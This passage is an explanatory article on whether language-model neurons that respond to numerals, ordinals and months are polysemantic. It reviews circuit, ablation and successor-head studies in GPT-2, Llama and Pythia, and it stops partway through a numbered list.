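# Polysemantic neurons that respond to numbers, rankings, months and other ordered sequences in language models

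## Neurons, directions and ordered sequences

Language models such as GPT-2 and Llama are neural networks that predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Each contains tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons, units that turn the current state of the computation into a single number called an activation. Suppose a neuron has a high activation on "2", "second" and "February", and an activation near zero on most other words. A researcher could interpret it as responding to three concepts (a numeral, a ranking word and a month) or to one, the second item in a sequence.

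This trio is an illustration, not a documented neuron, but real models contain similar neurons. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) reports neurons whose activation spikes on every tenth numeral, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes a Llama neuron with the same activation pattern in questions about hours, months and weekdays. The disagreement also matters in practice, because anyone who wants to read or change the month in a model's internal state needs to know whether anything in that state represents the month alone.

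### Tokens, the residual stream and the parts that add to it

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "February" is typically one token, though the same word with a space in front is often a different one. The model then looks up a vector for each token. This vector starts the residual stream, a running total at each token that every layer reads from and adds to. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector has 4,096 entries.

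Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers do the adding. An attention head moves information between tokens. At each token, it computes how much weight to give to the earlier tokens and adds a transformed copy of their information. Gould and colleagues study what they call successor heads, which turn an item of an ordered sequence into the next one, such as "Monday" into "Tuesday". An MLP layer processes each token's vector separately. The neurons discussed here are the hidden units of these MLP layers. GPT-2 Small has 12 MLP layers, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32, each with about 14,000 neurons.

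Attention heads have usually moved information between tokens before an MLP layer runs, so the vector at one token holds information about others. "The neuron responds to February" can therefore mean that its activation is high at the word "February" itself, or at the end of a question about February, where the token is not a month. Feucht and colleagues measured their neurons at the end of the question.

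### What one neuron computes

Let *x* be the residual stream vector at one token, after a rescaling step that does not matter here. A plain neuron, the kind in GPT-2, has a read vector *r* and a write vector *w*, both as long as *x*. It computes

*a* = *f*(*r* · *x* + *b*)

and adds *a* times *w* to the residual stream. The dot product *r* · *x* is large when *x* points the same way as *r*. The constant *b* shifts the threshold, and *f* is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output of the whole layer is the sum of what its neurons add. Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, describe the same thing from the layer's side, as two linear maps with a nonlinearity between them: the first map holds all the read vectors and the second all the write vectors.

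*r* and *w* need not relate to the same word. A neuron could respond to "February" and add a vector that makes "March" a more likely next token, so a full description of a neuron must include its effect on the output as well as what activates it.

Llama models use a gated neuron, which has three vectors: gate *g*, up *u* and down *d*. It computes

*a* = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

and adds *a* times *d* to the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, with the formula SiLU(*z*) = *z* / (1 + e^(−*z*)). It is close to *z* when *z* is large and positive, and close to zero when *z* is large and negative. If *g* · *x* is 4 and *u* · *x* is 2, the activation is about 7.9. If *u* · *x* is −2 instead, the activation is about −7.9, and the neuron subtracts the vector it would otherwise have added. If *g* · *x* is −4, the activation stays near zero either way.

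Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated neuron detects two directions, where a plain neuron detects one, and that its strong activations can have either sign. In principle, a neuron could use *g* to pick out members of any ordered sequence and *u* to pick out the second item, so neither vector alone would explain its behaviour. A list of the texts with the highest activations would also leave out strong negative activations, and one of the neurons that Feucht and colleagues examine never has a positive activation on their prompts.

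### Directions, features and the word "polysemantic"

A direction is a vector in a space of activations. Projecting an activation onto it gives one number, which measures how far the activation points that way. If a layer has two neurons with activations 3 and 4, projecting onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Projecting onto (1, 0) gives 3, the first neuron's activation. A neuron is therefore one direction among many in its layer's activation space, and useful directions don't necessarily line up with individual neurons.

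A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Gould and colleagues use the word for a single interpretable direction, and Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, do much the same. A broader definition also includes properties that need a subspace of several dimensions. The months may be an example, since no straight line can keep them in order and also put December next to January.

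A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several concepts that an observer counts as distinct, and monosemantic if one concept explains its responses. A common example of a polysemantic neuron, from Bricken and colleagues, is one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) reports a nearly monosemantic neuron in a translation model, whose ten top words are nine months and "presidential".

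Many definitions are stricter and require the concepts to be *unrelated*. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses this wording, and Bricken and colleagues write of "seemingly unrelated inputs". The stricter wording makes little difference for a neuron that responds to HTTP requests and Korean, but it determines whether a neuron that responds to "2", "second" and "February" counts as polysemantic, because these concepts are different but plainly related.

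The count also depends on the observer's vocabulary. An online essay, *polysemanticity is a misnomer*, gives the example of tarouf, an Iranian concept with no single English word, and asks whether the several English words needed to describe it would look polysemantic to a native Persian speaker. English does have a phrase for what the trio shares ("second in order"), but a list of activating words does not include that phrase.

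People often confuse polysemanticity with superposition, which is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, as overlapping directions. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features can share it at angles of 120 degrees. A signal of size 1 along one of them then shows up as −0.5 along each of the others, which does little harm if the features seldom occur together. If the plane's axes are two neurons, each neuron must react to at least two of the features, because an axis can be perpendicular to at most one of them. Superposition would thus make neurons polysemantic, but it is a hypothesis about storage, whereas "polysemantic" only describes what an observer sees. Bricken and colleagues give a single-neuron example in which training favours a polysemantic response without superposition.

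### Methods for examining a neuron or a direction

Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average, and the resulting drop in the model's performance indicates what the component contributed. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher can run the model on the scrambled sequence "8 1 4", copy in one component's activation from a run on "1 2 3", and measure how far this restores the correct prediction. Both methods work on single neurons. *One is 1* (L, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used patching to identify two "number neurons" in GPT-2 Small, though only with digit prompts.

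A probe is a small model, usually linear, that learns to predict a property, such as the last digit of a number, from a language model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the language model may not use it. One way to test whether it does is steering, which changes an activation along chosen directions to see whether the output changes to match.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without being told what to look for. It is a network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each activation vector *x* from a few of them:

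*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here each *d* is a learned direction, each *f* is the strength of that direction on the current input, and *b* is a constant vector. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the strengths, and the second penalty pushes most strengths to zero. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons, using sets of 512 to 131,072 directions.

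### Position and kind of sequence

An ordered sequence is a set of words or symbols with a conventional order. Gould and colleagues used eight in their tests: numerals up to 200, number words up to "twenty", ordinals (ranking words) from "first" to "tenth", days of the week, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and the letters of the alphabet. Any item can be written as a pair of its position and its kind of sequence. "February" is (2, month), "second" is (2, ordinal) and "B" is (2, letter). Position here means the item's place in its sequence, not the word's place in a sentence.

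Assigning the pair takes some care. "Tuesday" has position 2 only if the week begins on Monday. The token "second" is (2, ordinal) in "the second door" but a unit of time in "a second later", and "May" and "March" are verbs as well as months. "V" is both the fifth Roman numeral and the 22nd letter. A neuron that responds to "second" in every context might be responding more to units of time than to ranks, and a list of isolated words would not reveal this. Months also repeat, with "January" following "December", whereas numerals do not return to 1.

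A neuron's response can repeat at regular intervals along a sequence that does not itself repeat, such as the whole numbers. This interval is the neuron's period, so a neuron with period 10 responds the same way to 2, 12 and 22. A model can also encode a number *n* periodically, as an angle that completes a full turn every *T* steps. The angle is represented by the two values cos(2π*n*/*T*) and sin(2π*n*/*T*), a pair that researchers call a Fourier feature.

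### Four response profiles

The table shows four ways a neuron could respond to eight tokens. "Yes" means a strong activation. The profiles are idealised, and the "mixed" column is one of many possible mixtures.

| Token | Position and kind | Any member | Position 2 | Period 10 | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | (2, numeral) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "12" | (12, numeral) | yes | no | yes | no |
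| "second" | (2, ordinal) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "February" | (2, month) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "March" | (3, month) | yes | no | no | no |
| "Tuesday" | (2, weekday) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "B" | (2, letter) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| "cat" | none | no | no | no | yes |

Every column has a "yes" for "2", "second" and "February", so a neuron's response to these tokens does not show which profile it has. "March" distinguishes a neuron that responds to any sequence member from one with period 10, "12" distinguishes period 10 from position 2, and "cat" reveals the mixture. A researcher who tested only items with position 2 could not tell the first three profiles apart.

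If the neuron responds to any member of an ordered sequence, one broad concept covers its responses. Whether it counts as polysemantic depends on whether an observer accepts "item of an ordered sequence" as a concept or counts numerals, months and letters separately. The neuron would be of little help in finding a direction for February, because it responds just as strongly to "March". But if its activation rose steadily from "January" to "December", the size of its response would encode position, which a table recording only whether the neuron responds would not show.

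The label "polysemantic" would be most misleading for a neuron that represents position 2. It responds to words from five lists, but a single abstract quantity, position in the list, accounts for all of them. Its activation would not indicate the kind of sequence, so distinguishing "February" from "Tuesday" would require some other part of the model's state.

With period 10, the neuron again follows one rule, roughly "the last digit is 2", and is monosemantic by that rule. The rule fits numerals better than months, because it groups "February" with "December", and few people have a concept that groups them this way. Someone searching for the number 2 would find this neuron ambiguous and would have to combine it with neurons of other periods to recover the number.

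The mixed neuron is polysemantic under every definition quoted above, and ablating it to remove the model's representation of "February" could also disrupt "cat". But this classification depends on our not having found a concept that the items share. If the neuron turned out to respond to the captions of cat calendars, for example, that single concept would cover all the items.

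## Neurons identified by the text they respond to most

Researchers often find out what a neuron responds to by running a large collection of text through the model and reading the passages where the neuron's activation is highest. A 2023 report claimed, based partly on this method, that single neurons in GPT-2 Small respond to numbers, rankings and months. An older result from a translation model suggests instead that each sequence has a separate neuron.

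### A month neuron and a number neuron in a translation model

Fahim Dalvi and colleagues published *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* in 2018. One of their models, trained on United Nations documents, translated English into French. It was a recurrent network, an older design than the transformers discussed here, which reads a sentence word by word and updates a state vector as it goes. The "neurons" in this study are the roughly 2,000 entries of that vector, not hidden units of an MLP layer.

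To find the neurons for a property, the researchers trained a linear probe to label each word (as a month, for example) and ranked the neurons by the size of the probe's weights. For months, a couple of neurons accounted for a quarter of the total weight. Locations needed many more neurons to reach the same share. The paper then lists the ten top words for some individual neurons, including the nearly monosemantic month neuron mentioned earlier and a number neuron:

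- Neuron 1925: August, July, January, September, October, presidential, April, May, February, December
- Neuron 1590: 50, 10, 51, 61, 47, 37, 48, 33, 43, 49

The lists do not overlap. Each neuron seems to indicate one kind of sequence. An item's position in that sequence has no visible effect on its place in the list, since August is listed first and February ninth.

A list of ten words can leave out others that the neuron responds to, though. The first list omits March, June and November, which is little reason to think the neuron does not respond to them. Similarly, the absence of "2" does not rule out a response to numerals. The lists may also omit strong negative activations. Another neuron in the study, 1902, for example, has a high positive activation on "Supports" and a high negative one on "misappropriated".

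### Neurons 934 and 1721 in GPT-2 Small

In *One is 1*, written during a 2023 research hackathon, L and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 Small uses the same components to continue sequences of digits, number words, months, weekdays and letters. A typical prompt was "1 2 3 4", which the model should continue with "5". They corrupted the prompt by replacing the last item with a copy of the one before it, giving "1 2 3 3", and then patched activations from the intact run into the corrupted run. A component scores 1 if patching it fully restores the model's preference for the right answer.

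Most of the sequences gave similar results. Layer 9 scored highly for all of them, and the MLP layers scored up to 0.6 and the attention layers up to 0.2. The same attention head in layer 9 scored highest for digits, number words, months and weekdays. Of the ten highest-scoring heads for digits, nine were also in the top ten for number words, eight for months, eight for weekdays, and only four for letters, a sequence that GPT-2 Small often fails to continue.

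In another test, L and colleagues kept the ten heads that helped most with digits and replaced the output of all other heads with an average. The model kept 88% of its original score on number words and on months, but only 65% on digits. They warn against relying on these figures because they had few prompts and took the averages from other rising sequences, so the replaced heads still carried some of the information that the test should have removed.

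There is much less evidence on the two "number neurons", neuron 934 in layer 9 and neuron 1721 in layer 10. They stood out when L and colleagues patched the neurons of those layers one at a time on digit prompts. L and colleagues report a "patch improvement" of more than 0.2 for neuron 1721. If this figure is on the same scale as the scores for attention heads, one neuron out of the 3,072 in its layer restored about a fifth of the lost preference.

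The report also uses Neuroscope, a website that shows the texts with the highest activations for each neuron in several language models, to examine neuron 1721. The site showed strong activations near numbers. The report's summary goes further, listing neurons, "albeit polysemantic", that "activate on numbers, rankings, months, and other analogous sequences".

The published examples do not establish this. L and colleagues reproduce one text for neuron 1721 and none for neuron 934. *Locating Cross-Task Sequence Continuation Circuits in Transformers* (Lan and Barez, 2023), the first version of a later circuit study by the same lead author, also includes a text for neuron 1721. It comes from a statistical table with rows for February, March and April 2000. Each complete row has three figures, and the third is the first minus the second, as in a table of exports, imports and trade balances.

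Month names, years and decimal figures appear within a few tokens of each other in such a table. Lan and Barez describe the strong activations only as "near number-type tokens", so it is unclear whether "March" itself activates the neuron or the figures around it do. The passage contains no ordinals. Neither publication shows unrelated text that activates either neuron, so the mixture of months and numbers is the only example given for calling them "polysemantic". For neuron 934, the only specific evidence is its effect on digit prompts.

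Choosing neurons by that effect is also biased, because it finds neurons that matter for digits, which may or may not matter for months. The similar layer scores do not show that both sequences use the same neurons, since they could depend on different neurons within the same layer. Patching neurons 934 and 1721 on month prompts would have tested this directly, but neither publication reports doing so. Lan and Barez add that the two neurons contribute only part of the effect on the output, and that combinations of neurons are probably involved.

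L and colleagues also spent a lot of time looking for a vector that would turn digits into another sequence when added to the model's internal state, but did not find one. If "2" and "February" differed only by a fixed vector for the kind of sequence, adding that vector should work. Their failure is weak evidence against this idea, since they may have tried the wrong vectors or layers.

### Descriptions of other neurons in GPT-2 Small

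Neuron 2670 in layer 6 looks narrower, judging by its page on Neuronpedia, a website that collects descriptions of neurons and of directions learned by SAEs. Users wrote three descriptions of the neuron and the language model GPT-4 Turbo wrote a fourth, and all four concern ordinals. One mentions only "second", "third" and the endings of "2nd" and "3rd", while another includes "sixth". If "sixth" activates the neuron as strongly as "second" does, the neuron indicates that a word is an ordinal but not which one. None of the descriptions mentions months or plain numerals. The page has no scores for the descriptions and no activations, so readers cannot check them.

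Neuron 640, in the same layer, looks more mixed. One description on Neuronpedia is "dates in different formats", and another is numbers in a sequence or part of a date. A third lists "January", "August", any numbers, "sub" and "Johnny", all in disjointed text or software logs. Responding to "Johnny" as well as dates and numbers would make the neuron polysemantic, unless it is responding to the style of a log file.

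People and language models can also describe the same neuron differently. Neuronpedia users describe neuron 2175 as responding to "more than" before a period of time, whereas GPT-4 Turbo describes it as responding to sequential numbers or numbers with units. For neuron 2238, users give a word repeated on both sides of "after", as in "year after year", whereas GPT-4 Turbo gives words related to numbers and time. The users' descriptions are more specific and would account for the numbers and units of time in GPT-4 Turbo's. If the users are right, searching the automatic descriptions for number neurons will turn up two that respond to phrases instead. Neuron 854 in layer 2 has only an automatic description, "numbers, especially when they appear in dates or sequences", which could be wrong in the same way.

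### Why top examples and short descriptions can mislead

Suppose a neuron has an activation of about 10 on years in tables, 6 on month names and 4 on ordinals. A website that shows the neuron's twenty highest activations will show only tables, because any large collection of text contains more than twenty of them. The neuron will appear to respond only to years. Adding more text does not help, because it also adds more tables.

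The choice of text also affects which examples appear on a neuron's list. Six of the ten numbers on the list for neuron 1590 lie between 47 and 61. United Nations documents contain many such numbers, partly because General Assembly resolution numbers begin with the number of the annual session, as in 48/10. A model trained and tested on novels might have produced a different list.

Dates make it harder to tell whether a neuron responds to months or to numbers, because they put the two side by side. In the table from Neuroscope, the vector at "March" cannot include information about the "2000" that follows, but by layer 10 attention heads may have added information about the numbers in the row above. A neuron that responds only to nearby numbers could therefore activate strongly on a month name.

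Automatic descriptions have these problems too, as well as some of their own. Willison's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports on a 2023 OpenAI study of the same name, which used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2. To score a description, OpenAI had GPT-4 predict a neuron's activations from the description alone and compared the predictions with the real activations. The descriptions captured more than half of the variance in activations for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%.

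A low score can mean that the neuron is polysemantic, that GPT-4 missed a concept that covers the examples, or that GPT-4 predicted badly from a good description. A high score would not show exactly what the neuron responds to, because "numbers and dates" reasonably describes both a neuron that responds to any member of an ordered sequence and one that responds only to the second item in each sequence.

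The models that write descriptions have improved since then. Neuronpedia offered to generate new descriptions with Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 and with Claude 4.5 Haiku by 2026. It still shows the GPT-4 Turbo descriptions, without scores. A better model will make fewer mistakes like the apparent ones for neurons 2175 and 2238, but it cannot describe weak responses that are missing from the examples it receives.

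*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) correlates neuron activations across five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points, using activations of every size over 100 million tokens rather than only the top examples. Between 1% and 5% of neurons had a counterpart that consistently activated on the same inputs, and most of these had a clear interpretation. A counterpart for neuron 1721 would suggest that its response pattern is not an accident of one training run. But correlations over ordinary text would still not separate a response to months from a response to the numbers beside them.

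### A sweep over isolated tokens

A better test would present the items one at a time and record every activation, high or low. The eight sequences that Gould and colleagues used contain 294 items. A single run records all 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 Small, so a researcher would not first have to choose neurons by their effect on digits. Neither L and colleagues nor Lan and Barez report such a test.

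The controls matter as much as the sequences:

| Tokens | What they test |
|---|---|
| All items of the eight sequences | whether the response depends on position, on the kind of sequence or on both |
| "dozen", "many", "winter", "calendar" | whether words about quantity or time are enough |
| "cat", "sub", "Johnny" | whether the neuron also responds to unrelated words |
| "May", "March" and "second" in short sentences that fix their meaning | whether the neuron responds to the word or to its meaning as a month or a rank |

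GPT-2 often has unusual activations at the first token of a prompt, which could distort the comparison, so each item should follow the same opening. Missing spaces could also distort it, because GPT-2 splits "eleven" into two tokens and "seventeen" into three when no space precedes them. Lan and Barez therefore put a space before every number word.

Positions 1 to 7 exist in all eight sequences, which gives 56 items for a direct comparison. A researcher can split the activation for position *p* and kind *k* into four parts:

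*a*(*p*, *k*) = *m* + *P*(*p*) + *K*(*k*) + *I*(*p*, *k*)

*m* is the average over all 56 items, *P* is the part that depends only on position, *K* is the part that depends only on the kind of sequence, and *I* is the remainder. A neuron that represents position 2 would have a large *P* at 2 and little else. A month neuron like the one in the translation model would have a large *K* for months. If a neuron responds equally to any sequence member, *P*, *K* and *I* would all be close to zero, and *m* would be well above the activations on the control words. A large *I* means that the neuron responds to particular combinations of position and kind, such as "second" and "March" but not "third" or "February", and no single quantity explains its responses. Periods of 10 would be visible only in the longer sequences, mainly the numerals up to 200.

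A sweep of isolated tokens could still miss what neurons 934 and 1721 do, because L and colleagues found them with prompts in which the model was about to continue a sequence. A second sweep could use short sequences such as "2 3 4" and "February March April", with scrambled versions as controls. If neuron 1721 activated strongly at the end of both ordered sequences and weakly at the end of the scrambled versions, it would be responding to sequences in progress and not just to individual months and numerals. It would still take an ablation or patching experiment on month prompts to show that GPT-2 needs the neuron to produce "May".

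## Removing components while a model continues a sequence

Three studies from 2023 removed or altered parts of a model to find which parts it needs to continue a sequence or choose a later number. Lan and Barez ran the same tests on months as on numerals, but they removed whole attention heads and MLP layers. Gould and colleagues removed single neurons, as did Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, but both groups did so only while the model processed numbers written in digits. None of these experiments shows whether a neuron that matters for numerals also matters for months.

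### Circuits for numerals, number words and months

Lan and Barez tested GPT-2 Small on continuing numerals, number words and months, using 1,536 prompts for each task. The prompts put other words between the items. One numeral prompt starts with "Anne born in 2. Chelsea born in 3", continues in the same way up to 5, and stops where the model should predict "6". They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct item minus the logit of an incorrect one. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

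The researchers removed a component by replacing its output with its output on corrupted prompts, which had random items in place of the sequence. They went through the components from the last layer to the first and back again, removing each one if the model kept at least 80% of its original performance without it. The remaining components form a circuit, a small set that can do most of the task without the others.

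GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. The numerals circuit kept 14 of them, the number-words circuit 19 and the months circuit 13, and eight heads are in all three. Lan and Barez give three of these the main roles in continuing a sequence:

- Head 4.4 (head 4 in layer 4, counting both from zero) detects neighbouring members of a sequence. In a prompt with months in order and numerals in random order, it attended from months to earlier months but not from numerals to earlier numerals.
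- Head 7.11 attends to preceding tokens and seems to pass information about the sequence to the end of the prompt.
- Head 9.1 attends strongly to the last item of the sequence and adds information about the next one.

The circuits also share head 0.1, but that head seems to react to repeated tokens of any kind, which are common in these prompts.

Lan and Barez then tried each circuit on the other tasks. The numerals circuit scored 113.52% on months, so it continued months better than the complete model did. This can happen because some heads make the correct answer less likely, and pruning removes them. The number-words circuit scored 103.64% on months and 87.35% on numerals. The months circuit scored only 43.74% on numerals and 32.36% on number words. A circuit for an unrelated task, completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", scored slightly below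 zero on all three.

The months circuit does badly on numerals partly because it lacks head 1.5, which attends from one item to others of the same kind. Removing that head from the numerals circuit lowers its performance by 28%. The months circuit also lacks MLP 11, the last MLP layer. Removing MLP 11 from the complete model lowered performance by 19.5% on months, just within the 20% drop allowed during pruning, and by 21.2% on numerals. The two circuits therefore differ in whether they include MLP 11 mainly because of where the threshold was set.

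The cross-task scores may also overstate how much the tasks share. Lan and Barez describe choosing random items from a similar type of sequence, so a corrupted month prompt may still have contained months, in the wrong order. Components outside the circuit could then still supply the information that the answer is a month, and the numerals circuit would only have to supply its position.

The next table gives the loss in performance when one component is missing from the complete model.

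| Component removed | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1.5 | 14% | 38% | 13% |
| Head 4.4 | 13% | 52% | 54% |
| Head 7.11 | 47% | 62% | 47% |
| Head 9.1 | 9% | 30% | 44% |
| MLP 0 | 63% | 96% | 85% |
| MLP 8 | 25% | 43% | 41% |
| MLP 9 | 71% | 84% | 84% |
| MLP 10 | 33% | 42% | 33% |

In this table, removing head 9.1 from the complete model has little effect on numerals, but removing it from the pruned numerals circuit reduced performance by 35%. Lan and Barez suggest that the complete model has backup heads for numerals, which pruning removes. A small drop in performance after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component has no role in a task.

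### From months to rankings in head 9.1

To see what head 9.1 writes, Lan and Barez took the vector for a token after the first MLP layer and multiplied it by the matrix that the head applies to whatever it attends to. They then converted the result into logits. These are the three tokens with the highest logits for some inputs:

| Input | Top three outputs |
|---|---|
| "78" | "79", "80", "81" |
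| "six" | "seventh", "eighth", "seven" |
| "March" | "fifth", "seventh", "fourth" |
| "August" | "ighth", "eighth", "ninth" |

For numerals from 1 to 100, the next numeral was among the head's top five outputs 87% of the time, compared with an average of 3% across all heads. For number words, the figure was 91%. When the input was a month, the head produced ordinals instead of months. It produced the next rank, such as "third" for "February", 31.25% of the time, and no other head did this.

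That score is better evidence that the head connects months with ordinals in general than that it computes the exact next position, because a head that produced five different ordinals at random from "first" to "twelfth" would include the right one about 42% of the time. The five outputs for "March" are the ordinals from "third" to "seventh". The individual outputs are more persuasive than the score, because those for "March" and "August" are close to the correct ranks.

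The ordinals are puzzling because the complete model loses 44% of its performance on months when head 9.1 is removed. If the head's output favours "ninth" over "September", something later in the model probably has to convert the ordinal into the month. MLP 9, which comes directly after the attention heads of layer 9, could do this. Its neurons would then receive similar information from head 9.1 after "August" and after "eighth", and a neuron that responded to both would be responding to a single quantity, position. This is a conjecture, and the head may also write month information that the conversion into logits does not reveal.

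### What MLP 9 contributes

MLP 9 has the largest effect of any component on numerals and months combined, apart from MLP 0, which is about as important. The paper's main text gives the loss from removing MLP 9 as more than 90%, but its results table gives 71% for numerals and 84% for the other two tasks, as given above.

Lan and Barez also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream after an earlier layer to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. In 1,531 of the 1,536 numeral prompts, the predicted token changed at MLP 9 from an item already in the prompt to the next item in the sequence. The same change occurred in 1,495 of the month prompts and 1,396 of the number-word prompts.

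Some prompts with number words were exceptions. After "six seven eight nine", the lens gave "10" at MLP 9 and "ten" only at MLP 11. For some other prompts, it gave the last item as a numeral at MLP 8, although the prompts contained only words. In these cases, the model seems to compute a quantity before it computes how to write it, as we would expect if numerals and number words shared a representation of position.

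Tasks that rely on the same layer could still depend on different neurons within it. A layer can also matter to many tasks for reasons unrelated to sequences. MLP 0, for example, probably matters because it refines the vector for each token before later layers use it. Even the circuit for the unrelated task about Mary and John included every MLP layer.

A later version of the study lists neuron-level analysis as future work. The obvious experiment would be to remove each neuron of MLP 9 in turn, on numeral prompts and on month prompts, and compare the 100 neurons with the largest effects on each. Two unrelated sets of 100 from the layer's 3,072 neurons would share about three neurons by chance. An overlap of 30 or 40 would be good evidence that the tasks share neurons, but it would not show whether those neurons represent position or do something more general, such as strengthening any confident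 prediction.

### Sequence heads and arithmetic in Llama-2-7B

Lan and Barez extended their study to Llama-2-7B, a model with about 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small. They found the heads that the model uses to continue each type of sequence and removed them while it did arithmetic, with 50 prompts of each type. Removing the heads for months caused errors on 92% of single-digit additions and 74% of subtractions. Removing the heads for numerals caused errors on 62% of additions and 72% of subtractions, while removing random heads caused errors on 15.6% and 12.4%.

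Surprisingly, removing the month heads damaged addition more than removing the numeral heads did. But the two sets may differ in size, and removing the larger set would tend to do more damage whatever its heads were for. The comparison with random heads is more useful because it suggests that heads important for months also play some role in arithmetic with digits.

Heads 5.25, 16.0 and 20.17 also mattered for calendar questions. The complete model correctly answered that nine months after August is May. Without these three heads, it answered November, whereas removing random heads left the answer unchanged. The ablated model still named a month, so it kept the right type of sequence but lost the correct position in it.

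The same heads matter in Spanish. Removing either head 16.0 or head 20.17 stopped the model from continuing "uno dos tres", although it could still continue "seis siete ocho" until more heads were removed. The test used only two Spanish number-word prompts because Llama-2-7B could not reliably continue others. After "dos tres cuatro cinco", for example, the complete model produced the numeral "6" instead of "seis".

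### Why a single neuron cannot compute "greater than"

Hanna and colleagues studied an MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. Their prompts had the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. GPT-2 does this well. On average, it gave valid end years a total probability 82 percentage points higher than invalid ones. The circuit for the task includes MLPs 8 to 11 and several attention heads, including head 9.1, which also helps GPT-2 find the next item of a sequence.

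Hanna and colleagues tested each neuron in MLP 10 by replacing its direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a prompt whose start year ended in "01". For most of the 3,072 neurons, the replacement had almost no effect. A task can thus depend heavily on a layer while using only a small part of it, so numerals and months could use different neurons in the same layer.

No single neuron computed "greater than", and there is a mathematical reason why none could. A neuron's write vector is fixed, so its direct effect on the logits is a fixed pattern over the possible end years, which a different start year can only scale. The task needs the pattern itself to change:

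| Start year | Effect on "30" | Effect on "50" | Effect on "70" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | raise | raise | raise |
| 40 | lower | raise | raise |
| 60 | lower | lower | raise |

No row is a multiple of another, so one neuron cannot produce all three. Several neurons together can, because the sum of their patterns changes shape as their activations change. In MLP 10, the ten most important neurons produced a rough version of the right pattern, and the top 100 or 200 produced a much sharper one.

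The neurons' individual contributions would be hard to recognise as parts of a comparison. The fourth most important neuron favoured later years whatever the start year. The tenth made all years less likely when the start year was in roughly the last decade of the century. The third had no effect for start years from about 10 to 50 and had a distinct pattern for the others.

The same restriction applies to sequences. A single neuron cannot directly turn "February" into "March" and "June" into "July" while leaving the other months alone, because the two changes need different output patterns. A neuron that responded to "2", "second" and "February" could raise "3", "third" and "March" together, but other components would have to select the right format. A description of that neuron alone will therefore look incomplete, even if the neuron represents position perfectly.

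Hanna and colleagues also looked for a simpler representation of the start year. When they reduced the inputs of the MLP layers to two dimensions, the years lay in order along a curve. But removing those dimensions barely changed the model's performance. Removing all the start-year information that a linear method could extract from the attention heads' output lowered the 82-point difference only to 65, so the model did not rely on the ordered representation alone.

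### Successor heads and their other jobs

Head 9.1 in GPT-2 Small counts as a successor head because its output on numerals favours the next item. Lan and Barez note that they and Gould and colleagues discovered such heads independently. Gould and colleagues found them in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, and studied head 0 in layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B (L12H0) most closely.

Attention patterns are a less reliable way to identify these heads. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three models with roughly a billion active parameters on sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers. In all three, the top prediction was the correct next item in 76% to 81% of cases. The study then searched for heads that attend mainly to the most recent item. In OLMo 1B and OLMoE, the leading candidates gave that item at least 78% of their attention. In Pythia 1B, the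 leading candidate gave 91% to the token before the most recent item and 7% to the item itself.

The study concludes that Pythia 1B continues sequences by a different mechanism. But the search might have picked the wrong head, since attention shows where a head gets its information but not how it uses that information. Either way, a head's position in one model is a poor guide to the position of the corresponding head in another, even within the same model family.

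To find out what L12H0 does in ordinary text, Gould and colleagues sampled 128 passages of 512 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. At each token, they replaced the head's direct contribution to the output with its average. They first classified the cases where removing L12H0 worsened the prediction of the correct token more than removing any other head did. They also classified all the predictions that L12H0 improved, weighting each by the size of the improvement.

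| Behaviour | Share of predictions where L12H0 mattered most | Share of total improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Next item in a sequence | 43.4% | 38.2% |
| Acronyms | 23.8% | 10.8% |
| A later item in a sequence | 18.9% | 10.5% |
| Copying an earlier token | negligible | 11.7% |
| Other | 14.0% | 28.7% |

An example of the acronym behaviour is predicting "MR" after "Medical Research Council Technology (", and an example of the third category is predicting "third" when the head attends to "first".

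The first and third behaviours may be a single behaviour that the researchers counted twice. L12H0 tends to assign higher logits to items beyond the next one than to items before the current one, so a head that increments imprecisely would also produce later items. Acronyms are harder to explain this way. A head that both continues sequences and completes acronyms is polysemantic even under the strict definition, which requires unrelated concepts.

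A neuron is more limited than an attention head, which applies a whole matrix to the vector it attends to and so can produce completely different outputs for different inputs. For example, "second" can lead to "third" while "Medical" leads to "M". L12H0 is therefore a well-measured case of one component performing several tasks, but it is little evidence that neurons mix sequences with unrelated concepts.

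### First-layer neurons that follow the last digit

Gould and colleagues also removed individual neurons in the first MLP layer of Pythia-1.4B. They used the numerals from "0" to "99" and a short path through the model:

1. Look up the vector for a numeral, such as "36", and pass it through the first MLP layer.
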